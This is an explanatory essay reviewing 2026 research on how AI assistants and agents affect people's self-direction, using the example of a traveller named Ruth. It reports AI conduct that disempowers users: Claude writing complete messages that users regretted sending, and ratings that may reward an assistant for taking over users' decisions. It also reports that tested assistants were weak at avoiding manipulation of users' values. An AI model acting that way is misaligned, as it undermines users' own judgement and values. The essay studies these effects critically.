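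The participants with the least predictable lives reported the largest gains. This fits the case of Ruth's brother Paul, who gains more than she does because he could do less without the software. But these participants also used AI for more sensitive matters, where bad advice could do more harm. Participants also often worried about their abilities. Travis, who relied on AI for data analysis, caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head. Few of those who felt more capable in their own lives felt more able to influence how AI would affect society.

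### Accepting a wrong answer

Someone can feel capable while relying entirely on a machine's judgement. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgement. The paper contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately gives a tool a limited task, as when using a calculator.

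In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 participants answered puzzles a total of 9,593 times. The puzzles came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions made it answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

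Participants who could consult the chatbot did so more than half the time. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made them more confident, even after errors.

The 15-point fall in accuracy is the better evidence of surrender. Copying a wrong answer doesn't lower the accuracy of someone who couldn't have solved the puzzle anyway. For accuracy to fall below that of people working alone, the chatbot must have led some participants to wrong answers on puzzles they would otherwise have solved.

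Relying on the chatbot may still have been sensible. Suppose it is right on a proportion *p* of the puzzles and its effects stay the same. The average change in accuracy, in percentage points, is then 25*p* − 15(1 − *p*), or 40*p* − 15. This is positive whenever *p* is above 0.375, so someone who only wanted right answers would do better with a chatbot that was right four times in ten than without one. The calculation assumes that people would trust such a poor chatbot as much as they trusted this one, which they might not if they noticed its mistakes. But it shows how a machine can help people get more answers right, and so increase their range, while they rely less on their own judgement.

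The pattern persisted under time pressure in the second experiment. In the third, Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle how they had done. This may have reduced surrender somewhat, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy. Participants surrendered more if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on a test of reasoning.

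These results concern one part of self-direction, using one's own judgement about facts. The puzzles had correct answers that the researchers knew, so participants didn't have to decide what to aim for. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the school where both researchers work, says the researchers argue that artificial thinking now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Experiments with short puzzles can't establish that. Copying an AI's answer about the price of a ball also gives up less self-direction than letting an agent decide how to honour Hanna Leitner.

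### Messages people wished they hadn't sent

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might ask AI to write her comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her position, her action doesn't fit her values, even though she still understands the plan and cares about the forest.

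A transcript seldom shows what someone did after closing the chat, so the researchers had software rate each conversation for its *potential* to disempower the user. They did not read the conversations themselves. Severe potential was rare. Its most common form, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At a rate of one in a thousand, a service with ten million conversations a day would have 10,000 such conversations. The risk was highest in personal matters such as relationships and health.

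Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to someone they were attracted to, and it gave them complete messages, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. Other users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. There was also some evidence of actual harm. Some users sent messages Claude had drafted and came back regretting it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

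This study comes closest to measuring self-direction, but it mainly measures how well a person's beliefs and actions fit their values. Sharma and colleagues say that their definition concerns outcomes rather than capacities, and that deferring to someone isn't necessarily disempowering. By that standard, an agent that correctly guessed Ruth's wish to see her brother would leave her no worse off, even if she had judged little for herself.

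Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Developers have long used people's ratings to teach assistants how to respond, so an assistant trained on such ratings may learn to write a user's whole message instead of asking what she wants to convey.

The share of conversations with at least moderate potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This finding is less certain because it comes only from conversations that users gave feedback on, and the kinds of people who give feedback may have changed. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which has a reason to prefer low figures, though the paper also reports the unfavourable trend.

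### The Human Agency Scale

In 2025, Yijia Shao and other researchers introduced a five-level scale for how much a person does when working with AI. The table lists the levels, using planning Ruth's trip as an example.

| Level | Division of labour | Ruth's trip |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI handles the task alone | Ruth sends one sentence and the agent books everything, as in case (c) |
| H2 | The AI needs minimal human input | It asks only when she has to arrive |
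| H3 | The AI and the person are equal partners and do better than either would alone | Each changes the plan in response to the other, roughly as in case (d) |
| H4 | The AI needs human input to complete the task | Ruth chooses the day, the route and the hotel, and the agent checks fares and fills in forms |
| H5 | The AI can't function without continuous human involvement | Ruth directs every step |

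The researchers treat H1 and H2 as automation and the other levels as ways of augmenting what people do. They first applied the scale to 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary, workers most often preferred an equal partnership. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human agency than experts considered technically necessary.

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) then used the scale to classify 249,834 real conversations with Claude from two weeks in April and May 2026. They placed 72 per cent at H4 and only 18.2 per cent at H1 or H2. Automation was most common in making presentation slides, at 58.7 per cent of conversations, and rare in personal medical guidance, at 4.9 per cent. Most kinds of task had conversations at every level, so how much people hand over apparently depends partly on their own habits.

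These figures may overstate how much people direct the work, because H4 is defined by what the AI needs from a person. A patient has to describe her symptoms to the software, for example, but she may then accept whatever it advises, so she supplies necessary input without directing the work. The definition of H3 is also a problem, because one conversation can't show whether the person and the AI did better together than either would have alone.

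The classification is hard to check. For each measure, the researchers compared a model's labels with their own on ten public conversations. The labels matched 56 per cent of the time at first, and the researchers revised the model's instructions until the labels matched on all ten. This is weak evidence that the model labelled a quarter of a million other conversations accurately, because the researchers had used the same ten to make the revisions. Privacy rules kept them from reading the other conversations.

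The data also leave out Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, where people are more likely to delegate as Ruth did in case (c). The results therefore describe people chatting with an assistant, and Shao and colleagues warn that they may not apply to agents.

Many people asked the AI for everything at once and in vague terms, which the researchers interpret as a habit of delegating. But people most often reworked what they received. The share who used the output unchanged fell from 21 per cent for trivial tasks to 13 per cent for those with the highest stakes, such as contracts and regulatory filings.

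At the highest stakes, however, people reworked the output less often than for tasks one step below (52 per cent of conversations compared with 60) and more often just asked for explanations (21 per cent compared with 11). Shao and colleagues first describe this as close scrutiny, and later as a possible weakening of oversight. Either could be right, since a person who asks what a clause means may be about to reject it or to accept it. The scale can't distinguish the two, though the difference matters a great deal for self-direction.

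### An AI that calls on people

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, put the AI in charge of the whole task. They were responding to an earlier review of many experiments, which found that combining people with AI tends to help when people alone do better than the AI alone, and often hurts when the AI does better. They suspected that people were poor at coordinating the work, so their system divides the task into steps and calls on the person for judgement, private information or permission, much as an AI agent calls on a program to look up a fare.

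The experiment had 32 participants, half of whom planned trips of several days while the other half outlined stories. Each participant did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with the AI-led system and one with an ordinary assistant that left the person in charge. Both systems used GPT-4o. Travel plans satisfied 86.7 per cent of the requirements when the AI led and 72.7 per cent when the person did. Twenty independent raters preferred the AI-led stories more often, and the writers reported less mental effort when the AI led. The travel planners did too, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

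The gain was mainly in range. The researchers wrote the travel scenarios, so participants were not planning their own trips. A program scored each plan on whether the flights existed, it stayed within budget and no restaurant appeared twice. The participants' own goals mattered more in the story writing, where one writer said the system had improved the structure while keeping the intended storyline.

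Some participants said that the AI-led system felt like a partner or a friend, while others felt "carried along". The system's manner may partly explain the feeling of partnership, because its designers had also told it to encourage people, make jokes and use emojis. Tang and colleagues write that "tool" here describes a way of coordinating work and doesn't reduce anyone's authority. They are right that a person can be used as a tool and remain an agent, but in their system the AI chooses which questions to ask. Ruth would get to decide between cost and comfort, but might never have a reason to mention her brother. Exercising her authority mostly when the AI asks would give her less control than being able to raise questions herself.

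Even so, the system asked people for their preferences at points where the answer affected the plan, which the agent in case (c) never did. A person with little time might keep more self-direction by answering five well-chosen questions than by supervising fifty steps badly. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened, because the researchers didn't compare the finished plans with what the participants would have wanted after more thought.

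### What people say they would keep

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. They gave each person nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and asked how much of each an AI agent should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, just ahead of communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51, and 31.8 per cent of answers for those tasks were "none". Across all tasks, people wanted to hand over everything in only 15 per cent of answers.

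Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate to it. With other factors held constant, their desire to delegate was 0.47 points higher for each extra point of trust on a five-point scale. People also wanted to delegate more if they expected to save money or had already used AI for the task, and less if they feared life would become less fulfilling. Worries about privacy made no clear difference after adjustment for the other factors.

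Respondents could also describe in their own words how the AI should work. Of the usable answers, 66.2 per cent asked for help or collaboration, 48 per cent asked for the AI to do something by itself, and about a quarter asked for both. One person wanted an agent to coordinate appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. But only 8.8 per cent of answers explicitly reserved a power to review, approve or overrule. Other respondents may have taken that power for granted or not thought about it.

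The survey measures which kinds of control over their own lives people expect to care about. Because the agents were hypothetical and participants didn't have to live with the results, it can't show how people would behave. Someone might rate travel as highly suitable for delegation and still regret how an agent planned a trip.

### Testing assistants and asking their makers

*HumanAgencyBench*, which Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, tests AI assistants rather than their users. It measures six behaviours that would support users' agency: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. The assistants showed low to moderate support overall. Anthropic's models did best on the whole but worst at avoiding value manipulation, and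 more capable models weren't consistently more supportive.

The benchmark tests conditions that might protect self-direction. It doesn't measure anyone's range or self-direction, because language models simulated the users and graded the responses. An assistant that scores well would probably have asked Ruth something before it paid, but a busy person could still click through its questions. The models it tested are also older than the ones people use now.

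AI companies have reported on the role of AI in their own research. In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the estimate. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities".

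Both statements are self-reported, and each serves the interests of the company that made it. A high figure for Claude helps advertise its abilities, while saying that people set the priorities reassures those who worry about losing control. The statements are also compatible, since a laboratory could let software lead a quarter of the work while its staff chose every major aim.

Neither statement shows how much self-direction the researchers keep. The 26 per cent is a share of the work, which is weak evidence of who made the important choices, as Jarred Sumner's small share of the recorded changes to Bun showed. A priority such as "make the models more reliable" is also vague, so whoever designs the experiments helps to decide what it means. Better evidence would be a record of who first proposed each line of research and how often people rejected or redirected the model's proposals.

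### Slow losses and unnoticed ones

The argument that people lose judgement through lack of practice is about change over years, but most of these studies cover much less time. Tang's participants worked with each system for 15 minutes. Beacock and colleagues asked people to look back on months of use, but had no measure of the participants' abilities before that use began.

A person's success with AI is also weak evidence of what she can do without it. Yan and Gašević (2026), in *Agentivism*, cite research in which students wrote better essays with AI but learned no more about the subject. They propose to count something as learning only if the person can later explain it, adapt it and use it with less help. Shao and colleagues found, encouragingly, that Claude was teaching in 67 per cent of the conversations in which people were trying to learn something, but they had no way to test what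 anyone remembered, so they could not tell whether people had learned by that standard.

Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which doctors who had repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosing without it. This supports the argument from practice for one kind of expert perception. It doesn't show that people who delegate their plans become worse at deciding what matters to them, which is harder to test because there is no agreed right answer. Researchers could give half of a group of new event organisers an AI agent for a year, then ask everyone to plan an event without one and to look for faults in a plan made by a machine. That would at least measure whether the organisers could still direct such work.

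What people say they want may not reveal a loss of agency either. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people didn't want to delegate significantly less of tasks that affected their identity or long-term well-being, once the researchers controlled for other factors. They may know which parts of an important task they can safely hand over, or they may not foresee what they would miss. The high ratings for conversations that might disempower people are just as hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings may reflect short-term preferences or a lasting wish to defer. People who knowingly choose to defer have less to complain about than people who don't notice they are doing it.

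Researchers could tell these people apart by showing them afterwards what the machine decided for them and which alternatives it passed over, then asking whether they would have chosen differently. Ruth might give her Wednesday flight five stars on the evening she books it, but only two after learning that she could have taken a train that stops in Cologne.
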